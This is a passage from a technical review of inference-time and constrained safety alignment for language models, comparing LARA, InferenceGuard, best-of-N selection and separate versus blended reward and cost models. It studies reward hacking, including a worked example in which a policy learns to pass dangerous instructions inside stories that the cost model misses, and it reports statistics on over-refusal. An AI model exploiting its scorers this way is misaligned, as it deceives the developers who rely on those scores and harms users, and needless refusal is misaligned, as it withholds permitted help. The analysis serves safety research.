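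$$B_K = \frac{C}{\sqrt{K}}\left(e^{2(R+\Lambda C)/\beta} + \tfrac12\, e^{4(R+\Lambda C)/\beta}\right).$$

Even with R, C, Λ and β all equal to 1, this term is about 345 for 20 answers per prompt. The theorem applies only if the total error is below a limit that can be at most 0.5 here, and getting the error that low would take about 9.5 million answers per prompt. The theorem shows that the calibration converges with unlimited data, but it gives no guarantee for a λ estimated from 20 answers per prompt.

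#### LARA's experiments

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B after fine-tuning both on the Alpaca instructions. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails rankings and calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. They then resampled the calibration data 10,000 times, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values as a cautious estimate.

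For Llama, they tried eight cost limits with best-of-20.

| Limit τ | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | Infeasible | – |

The method met every feasible limit. For limits from τ = −3.5 to −4.25, the average cost was 0.12 to 0.15 points below the limit, perhaps because of the cautious estimate. That overshoot is sizable relative to the available range, since λ can move the average by only about one point. At λ = 17.4, the system nearly always chooses the safest of the 20 answers, so meeting a stricter limit would require answers that the frozen model rarely writes.

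The main experiments used τ = −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, because Qwen started with a higher average cost. These values don't represent a common standard of safety, because the cost models learned only from rankings.

For Llama, the comparison with fine-tuned models used 1,024 *BeaverTails* test prompts, and the project's unified Beaver scorers rated the answers. Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ of 0.6 had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model frozen. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. With λ = 0 the answers were much more harmful, and with λ = 2 they were less helpful and little safer. Safe RLHF had the best balance overall.

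GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe RLHF first and best-of-20 about level with SafeDPO, but its ratings of best-of-20 barely changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver scores, so it seems to have rated one general quality, and its ratings could fail to reflect a trade-off between the two.

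This is plausible, but the Beaver scorers could also be overstating the effect of λ. Their training data is closely related to that of the scorers that selected the answers, so both sets of scorers may share some errors. Human safety labels for answers chosen at each λ would help decide between the two explanations.

### Steering each token

LARA's experiments also tested three token-level methods. All three made Llama less helpful than it was without steering, as measured by the Beaver scorers. The methods differ in how they score an unfinished answer. ARGS uses a reward model trained on complete answers, which may score a fragment incorrectly. For example, "To make a bomb at home" could begin a recipe or a warning. PARGS trains its scorer on fragments, but it assumes that the beginning of a preferred answer is always better than the beginning of a rejected one. CD-Q, the strongest of the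 three, trains a model to predict the finished answer's score.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds more directly, with a method called SITAlign. At each step, SITAlign takes the most likely next tokens and samples completions of the answer from each one. It scores these completions for helpfulness and harmlessness, estimates a new λ for that position, and draws the next token from the reweighted probabilities. It doesn't need a calibration set to find λ, but it requires a lot of computation. With ten candidate tokens and one completion for each, a 100-token answer would take 1,000 completions.

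Estimating λ with a quadratic approximation around λ = 0 avoids a search at every token. The approximation is most accurate when the right λ is small, so it may be least reliable on dangerous prompts that need a large penalty.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* reports that its method, SITAlign, had a 22.3% advantage in helpfulness on *PKU-SafeRLHF* prompts over a method that maximises a weighted mixture of scores. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the figure includes ties. SITAlign also met its harmlessness threshold. The threshold was chosen by grouping sampled answers by harmlessness score, where higher is safer, and having GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 labelled more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher as harmless.

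*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) found a similar pattern with SafeThink, a method that applies a threshold to the safety score of a model's partial reasoning. The share of safe answers rose sharply as the score approached the threshold, then levelled off at about 90%. Raising scores past the threshold therefore gains little, which favours a limit on safety over a fixed weight. But about one answer in ten above the threshold was still unsafe, so even perfect enforcement would leave considerable harm.

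### Keeping a budget for every answer

LARA controls an average over prompts, so it still allows safety compensation. InferenceGuard, the method in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025), instead gives each answer its own safety budget and searches for a helpful answer that stays within it.

In a constrained Markov decision process, the state is normally the prompt and the text so far. InferenceGuard adds the remaining budget z. It starts at the full budget, and each token's cost reduces it:

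$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

The discount factor γ is 0.999 in the experiments, so it has little effect over a short answer. Ignoring it, suppose the budget is 10 and three successive passages have costs of 3, 5 and 4. The remaining budget z falls from 10 to 7, then 2, then −2, so the third passage breaks the limit. If the second passage's cost had been 1, the third passage would have been acceptable. Because z reflects the costs so far, the system can treat the problem as ordinary planning, with an infinite penalty for any state in which z is zero or less, and it needs no Lagrange multiplier.

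#### The search and the critic

The main version of InferenceGuard generates 128 candidate continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter, and continues from those until the answer is finished or reaches 128 tokens. It heavily penalizes any candidate that has used up its safety budget.

An optional critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters, helps evaluate unfinished answers. It uses the language model's internal activations and the remaining budget to predict whether the finished answer will stay within the budget and how good it will be. Ji and colleagues trained it on five sampled answers to each training prompt, so it learns how the frozen model would normally finish an answer rather than how the search would.

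If no candidate seems safe, the system tries again and blocks every token that a failed candidate used at the same position. This makes the new candidates different, but it also rules out many of the most likely words, which may explain some awkward samples. In one, the model refuses a request about causing economic panic with the words "so we cannot engage this type conversation in the platform".

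#### What does "almost surely" require?

By the theorem, if the best policy for the infinite-penalty problem has a finite expected loss, it stays within the budget with probability one. This follows in one step because any positive chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected loss infinite. The finite-loss condition therefore assumes that some policy can always stay within the budget, and the guarantee applies to the exact optimum.

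InferenceGuard only approximates that optimum because it uses a large finite penalty, a limited number of candidates and a critic that makes mistakes. After the second failed attempt, the algorithm continues with the candidates it has, even if all of them look unsafe.

The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, so the remaining budget can't increase during an answer. But many of the average costs in the experiments are negative. Unless the budget tracker ignores negative values, safe text early in an answer could increase the budget for harm later, which would bring back safety compensation within a single answer.

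#### Results on Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3

Ji and colleagues set the budget at 10 and tested on *PKU-SafeRLHF* prompts. They compared InferenceGuard with best-of-N and with beam search, which also extends and prunes partial answers. Each baseline used either a fixed λ of 5 or the budget rule.

| Method | Alpaca-7B: reward | Within budget | Seconds | Beaver-v3: reward | Within budget | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
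| Model alone | 6.15 | 29.5% | 1.1 | 5.83 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Best-of-200, λ = 5 | 5.25 | 54.2% | 58 | 6.61 | 85.8% | 58 |
| Best-of-200, budget | 7.51 | 60.1% | 58 | 9.01 | 97.8% | 58 |
| Beam search, λ = 5 | 6.58 | 50.2% | 32 | 8.63 | 87.4% | 64 |
| Beam search, budget | 8.29 | 58.9% | 39 | 10.31 | 97.4% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard | 7.08 | 88.1% | 65 | 10.26 | 99.7% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | 91.0% | 71 | 10.27 | 100% | 39 |

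On Alpaca-7B, most of the improvement seems to come from retrying. InferenceGuard without a critic improves on beam search with a budget by 29 points, and the critic adds three more. On Beaver-v3, which already had safety training, the budget alone was nearly enough.

With the λ baselines, too, a lower average cost didn't mean that more answers stayed within the budget. On Alpaca-7B, best-of-500 with λ = 5 had an average cost of −1.27, against 0.42 with the budget rule, but only 52% of its answers stayed within the budget, against 66%. The comparison is less informative about LARA, because nobody calibrated the λ of 5 to a limit.

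An answer can meet the budget and still be unsafe, because the search and the evaluation used the same cost model and an answer's total cost depends on its length. When Ji and colleagues added a cost penalty to ARGS on Alpaca-7B, 76% of the answers met the budget, but most were very short and the average reward fell to 3.21. The 100% result therefore means that none of Beaver-v3's test answers had a total above 10 on this cost model.

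### Time, calibration and missing safe answers

InferenceGuard took 39 to 71 seconds per answer on V100 graphics processors, which were already old, while the model alone took little more than one second. Newer hardware would shorten the delay but would not change the ratio between the two times. LARA with best-of-20 should be much faster because the model can write 20 answers in parallel, but the user still sees nothing until the system has scored them all. A developer with few users or frequently changing limits may prefer to do this extra computation for each answer. With heavy traffic and a stable limit, training once is likely to take less computation overall. LARA's whole calibration used 40,000 answers, the same number that best-of-20 generates for 2,000 user requests.

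LARA depends more on its calibration prompts than InferenceGuard does. If users send a larger share of dangerous requests than the calibration set contains, the average cost can exceed the limit. Chittepu and colleagues say their cautious estimate of λ protects against this mismatch, but it comes from resampling the same prompts, so it can't account for requests missing from them. InferenceGuard's budget applies to each answer regardless of the mix of requests, though its critic may be less accurate on unfamiliar prompts.

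None of the selection methods can return a safe answer that the model hasn't written. If a model answers a prompt safely 5% of the time, 20 samples contain no safe answer 36% of the time. LARA then returns whichever harmful answer has the highest r − λc.

Pandit and colleagues state the condition explicitly for their version of best-of-N, which scores each answer by r − λ max(0, c − τ). They prove that the chosen answer exceeds the limit τ by at most ε if at least one candidate meets the limit and λ ≥ R/ε. As in their training theorem, the general condition on λ should be λ ≥ 2R/ε.

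They also had a human expert check the answers chosen by best-of-10 on 80 prompts. With their own model, 76 answers were safe and 73 were both safe and helpful, compared with 49 and 44 for their Safe RLHF baseline. These safety rates, 95% and 61%, are close to the 93.6% and 64.0% they found for single answers in a separate test, so choosing among ten may have added little. But 80 prompts are too few to rule out a moderate gain.

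A simple fallback is to add a prewritten refusal to every set of candidates, or to return one when every candidate exceeds the limit. This works only if the cost model rates the refusal as safe, which the developer can check in advance.

### Why more samples can make answers worse

Drawing more samples gives the system more chances to find a good answer, but also to find one that the scorers score too favourably. Suppose 39% of a model's answers to a prompt are safe and 60% are harmful in ways the cost model detects. The remaining 1% are harmful but pass the cost limit, and they earn the highest rewards. The system returns the highest-reward answer that passes the cost limit, or a harmful one if none passes.

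| Answers sampled | Chance of returning a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |

At first, extra samples help by making it more likely that at least one answer is safe. After about ten, more samples mostly help the system find the rare unsafe answer that the cost model wrongly gives a low score. Raising λ doesn't solve this, because the penalty depends on that score.

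*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. It proves that as N grows, the true quality of the chosen answer either rises steadily, falls steadily, or changes direction exactly once. The paper calls reward hacking inevitable, but its theorem also allows steady improvement. In the experiments, small reward models learned from the preferences of a larger one, whose score was treated as the true score. In some runs, the true score rose and then fell as N grew.

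Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, found the same problem with separate safety and task scores. Their system chooses among N possible movements for a simulated robot arm, and they added errors to the simulator that predicts the results. In one test, the system discarded every movement with a predicted safety violation and chose the best of the rest. When the predicted object positions were noisy, unsafe choices that passed this filter rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

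More samples still helped on average in the main experiments, which combined the two scores with equal weights. Increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty simulators and to 4.5% with an accurate one, so the simulators' errors cancelled about four fifths of the possible safety gain. Robot movements differ from text, but the selection works the same way.

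Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that, under mild conditions on the models, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal when judged by how often its answer beats another. That measure suits general quality better than safety, because it counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one as the same loss.

One remedy is soft best-of-N, which chooses at random but favours high scores, so a single overrated answer doesn't always win. Khalaf and colleagues found that it avoided the decline when they tuned the amount of randomness against true scores. In the robot experiments, it reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% for one type of simulator error but only from 9.8% to 8.2% for noisy object positions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes pessimism, which means trusting a high score less when it is uncertain, without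 retraining the reward model. For a cost limit, a developer could add a safety margin to the cost of unfamiliar answers. Choosing the margin, the amount of randomness or N still requires some reliable safety labels. Those labels should cover the answers that the system selects, because the cost model's mistakes are concentrated there.

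## Do separate reward and cost models resist exploitation better than one blended model?

Separate reward and cost models make it easier to see what a policy gives up during training, and an adjustable λ can limit needless caution. It is much less clear that they are harder to exploit. If the cost model mistakes a kind of harmful answer for a safe one, the policy can learn to give it while every measured quantity improves. The published comparisons favour separate models, but they change several parts of the method at once.

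### The case for two scorers

Annotators who judge helpfulness and harm separately should label more consistently, and reward and cost models trained on their labels should have fewer errors for a policy to exploit.

With separate averages for reward and cost, the developer can also see whether a gain in helpfulness came with a loss in safety. A blended score would rise by two points whether helpfulness rose by two with no change in safety or rose by five while safety fell by three.

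A blended model still allows such checks. Bai and colleagues trained a policy on one preference model, plotted its scores separately for ordinary requests and red-team prompts, and found that they had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness. But this method works only by sorting prompts, so it can't split the score of a single answer that is both useful and risky.

The third argument is that a fixed blended score keeps rewarding answers that look safer, whereas Safe RLHF lowers λ, the weight on cost, once the limit is met. Training then optimizes less strongly against the cost model.

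However, as the cost model's weight falls, the reward model's weight rises, so the reward model's errors matter more. If the cost limit still constrains the policy at the end of training, λ settles above zero and training keeps optimizing the policy against the cost model.

### Training still maximises one score

For any given λ, the policy maximises r − λc, minus the KL penalty. That is a single number, just like a blended score. Write each learned score as a true value plus an error, r = r\* + e_r and c = c\* + e_c. Then

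$$r - \lambda c = (r^* - \lambda c^*) + (e_r - \lambda e_c).$$

Training raises the whole sum, whichever bracket the increase comes from. An answer whose helpfulness is overrated by one point and whose harm is underrated by one point scores 1 + λ points too high, which is four points when λ = 3.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, treats reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model. That argument applies whether the score comes from one network or two.

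With separate models, the cost model is the only safeguard against harmful responses, because the reward model ignores safety. A blended model is also a single safeguard, so one serious error is enough to make either design exploitable. Separate models are more robust only if the cost model makes fewer serious errors about harm than a blended model would.

### When the cost model misses a kind of harm

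Suppose a cost model recognises plain instructions for something dangerous, but not the same instructions inside a short story.

| Answer to a risky prompt | Reward | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Plain instructions | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Instructions in a story | 4 | −3 | 3 |

The limit on average cost is −2, and the policy at first never writes the stories. Training could go like this:

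| Stage | Refusals | Plain instructions | Stories | Average reward | Learned cost | True cost | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Limit met | 85% | 15% | 0% | 0.6 | −2.1 | −2.1 | 15% |
| Stories found | 35% | 5% | 60% | 2.6 | −2.7 | 0.9 | 65% |

At the start, the average cost is above the limit, so λ rises and the policy learns to refuse. Then the policy comes across the stories. Reward rises by two points, the learned cost drops further below the limit, and λ falls. A developer watching these curves would think the model had become both helpful and safe, when it is more harmful than before training. The KL divergence grows too, but that alone wouldn't reveal the problem because it also grows in a successful run.

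A higher λ wouldn't fix this. By the formula for the best policy, the ratio of stories to refusals is

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(\text{story})}{\pi_\lambda(\text{refusal})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{story})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refusal})}\; e^{4/\beta}.$$

The two answers have the same learned cost, so λ cancels, but the KL weight β still matters. If the reference model writes one story for every 1,000 refusals, the best policy writes about one story for every 18 refusals at β = 1 and three stories for every refusal at β = 0.5.

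If the training data contains stories like these, either a blended model or a separate cost model could learn to penalise them. An annotator giving an overall preference would probably choose the refusal over the story, and an annotator labelling safety would mark the story as unsafe. If the data contains no such stories, both designs have to generalise from other dangerous answers, and there is no obvious reason to expect one to do it better.

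*IR³* (2026) proposes a more direct use of the multiplier. It first estimates which part of a learned reward comes from exploitable features, then trains the policy with a ceiling on that part. λ rises when measured hacking exceeds the ceiling and falls when it doesn't. This could suppress a trick that the developer has identified. If the hacking score doesn't detect a trick, λ stays low, as it does in the example.

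### When the cost model overrates caution

The opposite mistake is to treat a harmless answer as dangerous. Suppose a user asks how to kill weeds, and the cost model reacts to the word "kill", as the original one may do. A full answer has a reward of 3 and a learned cost of 1, although its true cost is −3. A cautious paragraph that recommends consulting a professional has a reward of 1 and a cost of −4. The cautious answer scores higher whenever

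$$1 + 4\lambda > 3 - \lambda,$$

which means λ > 0.4. With the correct cost for the full answer, λ would have to be above 2.

The adjustable multiplier is an advantage here. If the policy becomes much safer than the limit requires, λ can fall below 0.4, and the full answer scores higher again. A fixed weight would keep favouring the cautious paragraph. But λ is the same for every prompt, so if a group of truly dangerous prompts keeps the average cost near the limit, λ stays high for the question about weeds too.

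λ therefore responds very differently to the two mistakes. Excessive caution usually lowers the learned cost, which relaxes the penalty and allows some correction. Missed harm also lowers the learned cost and relaxes the penalty, but in that case the penalty should have been stronger.

Bai and colleagues trained their over-cautious early policies on a blended model. By the end of training, harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while helpfulness scores were still ordinary. They attributed this to the data. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the preference model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request. The policy could easily learn to say "I can't answer that" but had difficulty learning a better reply. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning stage partly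 solved the problem.

*Constitutional AI* reports a similar problem. Over-trained models could become too harsh, or add boilerplate reassurance to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

Better labels can help even without a separate cost model. Bai and colleagues wanted the preferred response to explain why a request is harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. The helpfulness guidelines for *PKU-SafeRLHF*, by Ji and colleagues, partly encourage such responses. When a user asks how to hurt someone with sulphuric acid, a refusal that adds safety advice ranks above "Sorry, I can't help you." This ranking discourages bare refusals, but a policy could exploit it by adding a lecture to every refusal.

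### One overall preference against two

Dai and colleagues had annotators relabel the answers from the first round of Safe RLHF with only one overall preference. They then trained a single reward model on those labels and used ordinary PPO. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy notably more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but the policy's gain in harmlessness was much smaller than the gain from Safe RLHF. The paper plots the win rates but doesn't give exact figures.

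The labels were also less consistent, with the agreement rates given earlier: 61.65% for the overall preference, 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. In quality checks, agreement between annotators and researchers fell from at least 90% to below 80%. (The project accepted a batch of separate labels only if it reached 90%, so part of that gap may come from the rejection of weaker batches.)

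How much is the extra consistency worth? As a rough model, suppose each annotator independently picks a shared "right" answer with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

The reported agreement rates imply that an annotator labels a comparison correctly with a probability p of about 0.74 for overall preference, 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.79 for safety. The information in one comparison is roughly proportional to (2p − 1)², which equals 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate. This gives 0.23 for overall preference, 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety. By this estimate, 10,000 helpfulness comparisons carry about as much information as 16,000 overall ones, and 10,000 safety comparisons carry about as much as 14,000 overall ones.

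Annotators agree more on each separate label than on an overall comparison, but the developer has to collect both kinds of separate label. Collecting 10,000 of each takes 20,000 judgements, while 14,000 to 16,000 overall comparisons would give similar precision. However, this estimate doesn't account for the fact that some disagreement about overall preference reflects different views about how much risk is acceptable. Collecting more overall comparisons would only average those views together.

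#### The larger comparison

For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues collected both single overall preferences and separate helpfulness and harmlessness preferences on the same pairs of answers. They used each kind of preference to train three Alpaca models, based on LLaMA-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. The table gives each trained model's win rate against its own starting model.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, single | Helpfulness, separate | Harmlessness, single | Harmlessness, separate |
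|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca-2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca-3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate preferences did better in all six comparisons. Helpfulness was 3 to 6 points higher, and harmlessness was more than 5 points higher for the two newer models but only 0.4 higher for the oldest. The table has no error bars. With 200 test prompts per model, a gap of 5.4 points would be about the size of the margin of error, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance alone.

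The result for Alpaca-1 is odd, because both earlier experiments used the same kind of starting model and found that separate models had a clear advantage in harmlessness, with a gap of 14 points in *BeaverTails*. The blended design seems to have improved a great deal since then, perhaps because of better annotation. In the newer project, annotators could see the safety labels and suggestions from GPT-4 when they gave their preferences. An annotator who already knows which answer is unsafe is less likely to overlook harm in an overall judgement.

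The helpfulness and harmlessness labels may also not be fully separate. In one published example, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer describes how to use an intermediary, and the other says that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The annotator preferred the second answer for harmlessness, as expected, but also for helpfulness. The annotator may have thought the bribery advice was bad (it includes having the official sign a non-disclosure agreement), or safety may have influenced the helpfulness judgement.

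### Labels, scorers or weighting?

Both of these experiments compare complete methods that differ in three ways, and any of the three could explain an improvement. The single-preference runs used overall labels, one scorer and no multiplier, while the others used separate labels, two scorers and an adjustable multiplier, λ.

| Comparison | Different labels? | Different number of scorers? | Different weighting? |
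|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, single-preference run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ji and colleagues, *PKU-SafeRLHF* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dai and colleagues, fixed weights | No | No | Yes |

The two-scorer runs also had more information about each pair of answers, with two rankings and two safety labels where the blended model had one overall choice. Two 7-billion-parameter scorers can also store more information than one.

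A system can have separate scorers without using a Lagrange multiplier. Chittepu and colleagues cite Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, as a case in which developers instead combined two reward models with a heuristic.

#### Does one model blur the two goals?

The best evidence comparing separate scorers with a blended one comes from *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026). They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's data, using six model sizes from two open families and three random seeds for each size. For every combination of size and seed, they trained one model on helpfulness comparisons, one on harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They didn't train any policies, so the results don't depend on λ.

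The table shows how often each type preferred the correct answer in a pair, where guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Should refuse, XSTest | Should respond, XSTest | Should refuse dangerous requests, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% | 0.22% |
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% | 95.78% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% | 41.56% |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the mixed models often do worse than the specialised ones, and this holds for each goal on its own. The 41.56% on dangerous requests is alarming because a policy trained on those scores would often be rewarded for complying.

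But neither specialist reliably distinguishes requests that should be refused from those that shouldn't. The harmlessness model almost always scores a refusal higher, even when the request is innocent, while the helpfulness model almost always scores compliance higher. On XSTest, the mixed model averages 75% accuracy across innocent and harmful prompts, and each specialist averages a little over 50%.

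Combining the helpfulness and harmlessness models' scores might do better, depending on the size of the score gaps. Suppose the helpfulness model scores complying a points above refusing, and the harmlessness model scores refusing b points above complying. If λ is the weight on harmlessness, the combined score is higher for refusing when λb > a. For one λ to work on both safe and dangerous requests, b/a has to be larger for the dangerous ones. Tanwar and Atanasova didn't test combined scores.

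Anthropic's red-teaming data also makes this harder than in Safe RLHF, where the labels can mark both answers to a prompt as safe. The Anthropic comparisons provide little training signal for scoring an innocent answer as safe.

Shared neurons may explain the interference. About half of the most active neurons in the helpfulness models were also among the most active in the harmlessness models, compared with the 30% expected by chance. When the researchers switched off these shared neurons in the mixed models, accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off neurons specific to one goal changed accuracy by at most about one point. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the helpfulness and harmlessness models into the mixed model tended to push its harmlessness judgements in opposite directions.

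Results from Bai and colleagues support separate scorers, at least for small models, but larger models may have less trouble combining the two objectives. When the weight on harmlessness in training rose from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that a blended model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score it accordingly. If so, a large enough network could contain something close to two scorers.

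### Two rewards in recent safety training

OpenAI used separate helpfulness and safety models without a constraint when it trained GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, each between 0 and 1. The reward is their product, h · s. An answer that fully satisfies the user but has a safety score of 0.2 earns 0.2, while a fairly useful answer within the rules, with h = 0.5 and s = 1, earns 0.5. When s is zero, the reward is zero however helpful the answer is.

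The helpfulness score also includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer alternative, so the policy can still earn reward for a useful response when it can't do what the user asked. Anthropic's early harmlessness data lacked this incentive.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with this reward and one to choose between complying and refusing. Three to five reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, compared the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

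| Human ratings | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |

The safety rates are close, but helpfulness improved substantially. The share of answers with the worst safety rating fell by a third. In a larger automated evaluation, the remaining unsafe answers also tended to be less severe.

This is good evidence that a reward for safe, partial help reduces over-refusal. It doesn't show that two scorers are better than one, because the baseline was refusal training, not a blended reward model. One model trained to rate how much an answer helps within the rules might produce much the same reward. The product is also open to the same attack as r − λc. If the safety model gives a perfect score to dangerous instructions in a story, the story can earn the maximum reward of 1, though that limit prevents a badly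 overrated answer from earning an enormous score.

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) give a model two opposing rewards on harmful prompts, one for exploring harmful ideas while it reasons and another for giving a safe final answer. A third reward encourages helpfulness on harmless prompts. Thinking through the dangerous reading of an ambiguous request is meant to help the model judge whether that reading is right.

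When the sum of the two safety-related rewards applied to the whole text, the reasoning became more and more harmful. Answers to harmless prompts also became less helpful, although the final answers to harmful prompts stayed safe. Training became stable when each reward applied only to its own part of the text. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among open models of its size and type.

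Using two rewards was not enough because adding them together obscured which part of the text had earned which reward. Safe RLHF can't solve this by crediting each reward to a separate part of the text, because helpfulness and harm are properties of the same answer. Both safety-related rewards in SEAR also come from one moderation model, so a mistake in that model affects both.

### Judges that share the cost model's mistakes

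Comparing the two designs requires a judge that doesn't share the training scorers' errors, and many of the published results lack one. Dai and colleagues graded their policies with unified scorers trained on the same three rounds of data as the policies, and Huang and colleagues evaluated theirs partly with the models that had produced their training preferences.

Evaluating a policy with a new cost model trained on similar data reveals only part of the original cost model's error. Suppose the error in a cost score has two independent parts. One comes from the data, such as a kind of harm that the annotators rarely saw, and any model trained on that data will share it. The other comes from chance in a particular training run. Suppose also that both parts follow bell curves and are equally large on average. If the cost model used in training underrates the cost of a policy's answers by four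 points, a second model trained on the same data will still underrate it by two points on average. Scoring the answers with the original cost model would reveal none of the error.

In the stories example, the data could account for the whole error. A second cost model would then give the same excellent average of −2.7.

Bai and colleagues checked more carefully by splitting their comparisons in half, training one preference model on each half, and using only one of the two to train the policy. The two models' scores were similar early in training, but later the held-out model's were lower. Larger preference models were more robust. But Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may fail in the same way, and crowdworkers' comparisons of policies from a later experiment didn't match the preference model's predictions.

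A judge can also favour one of the designs if it shares that design's definitions of helpfulness and harm. The Beaver scorers use the same definitions that a policy learns from separate labels, which differ from what a policy learns from overall preferences. GPT-4 avoids the shared training data, but Dai and colleagues' harmlessness instructions list the same 14 kinds of harm that their annotators used, which gives an advantage to a model trained on those categories.

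In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues had people grade the safety of answers and found that a cost of zero fell at the boundary between the safe and unsafe grades. In a related test, human preferences closely matched the scorers' rankings of answers from several models, including some unlike those in the training data. These results support using a cost model to compare ordinary models. They are weaker evidence about a policy trained against that cost model, because such training favors answers that the cost model scores wrongly.

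### The missing test

No published experiment seems to compare separate and blended scorers as the policy moves further from the reference model. It would take four versions of the method to separate the possible causes:

| Version | Labels | Scorers | Weight on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Overall preference | One | None needed |
| B | Separate | One, trained on both kinds | None needed |
| C | Separate | Two | Fixed |
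| D | Separate | Two | Adjustable λ |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of the labels, B with C the effect of a second scorer, and C with D the effect of adjusting λ. Version C needs a well-chosen weight, such as the value λ settles at in version D.

All four versions should have the same annotation budget, preferably measured in hours. If every judgement took equally long, labelling 10,000 pairs with two rankings and two safety labels each would take as long as collecting 40,000 overall preferences. The single-scorer versions should also get either one network as large as the two scorers combined or the average of two networks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes such averaging as a practical way to make a policy less sensitive to the errors of any one reward model, so a fair test shouldn't give the extra capacity only to the versions with separate scorers.

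The researchers would then train each version to several levels of KL divergence and measure true helpfulness and true harm at each level. Using the same β for all versions wouldn't be enough. Tanwar and Atanasova found that the mixed models' scores were closer to zero, so the same β would keep policies trained on them closer to the reference model and make the mixed models look harder to exploit. In Safe RLHF, the effective KL weight also depends on λ.

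A large KL divergence does not by itself show that a policy is exploiting its reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that an ordinary reward model produced poor policies without a KL penalty. A reward model trained to avoid overestimates produced better policies without the penalty than with it, even though the policy moved far from the reference policy. The relevant measure is the gap between the learned and true scores at each KL divergence.

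People who had no part in the original labelling should judge the answers, and the prompts should include both harmful requests and innocent ones that sound dangerous. Distinguishing a true harm rate of 5% from one of 8% would take about 1,050 labelled answers per version at each KL level. Four versions at five levels would therefore need about 21,000 safety labels, plus separate helpfulness ratings and repeated training runs. A cheaper first attempt could follow Gao, Schulman and Hilton in replacing people with fixed "gold" models, one for helpfulness and one for harm.

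Much of the training data already exists, because *PKU-SafeRLHF* has both overall and separate preferences on the same answers. If two scorers are harder to exploit, versions C and D should keep true harm low at KL levels where it has started to rise in A and B, without refusing more innocent requests. If only D does better, the improvement comes from the adjustable multiplier. If B does as well as C and D, most of the benefit comes from the labels.
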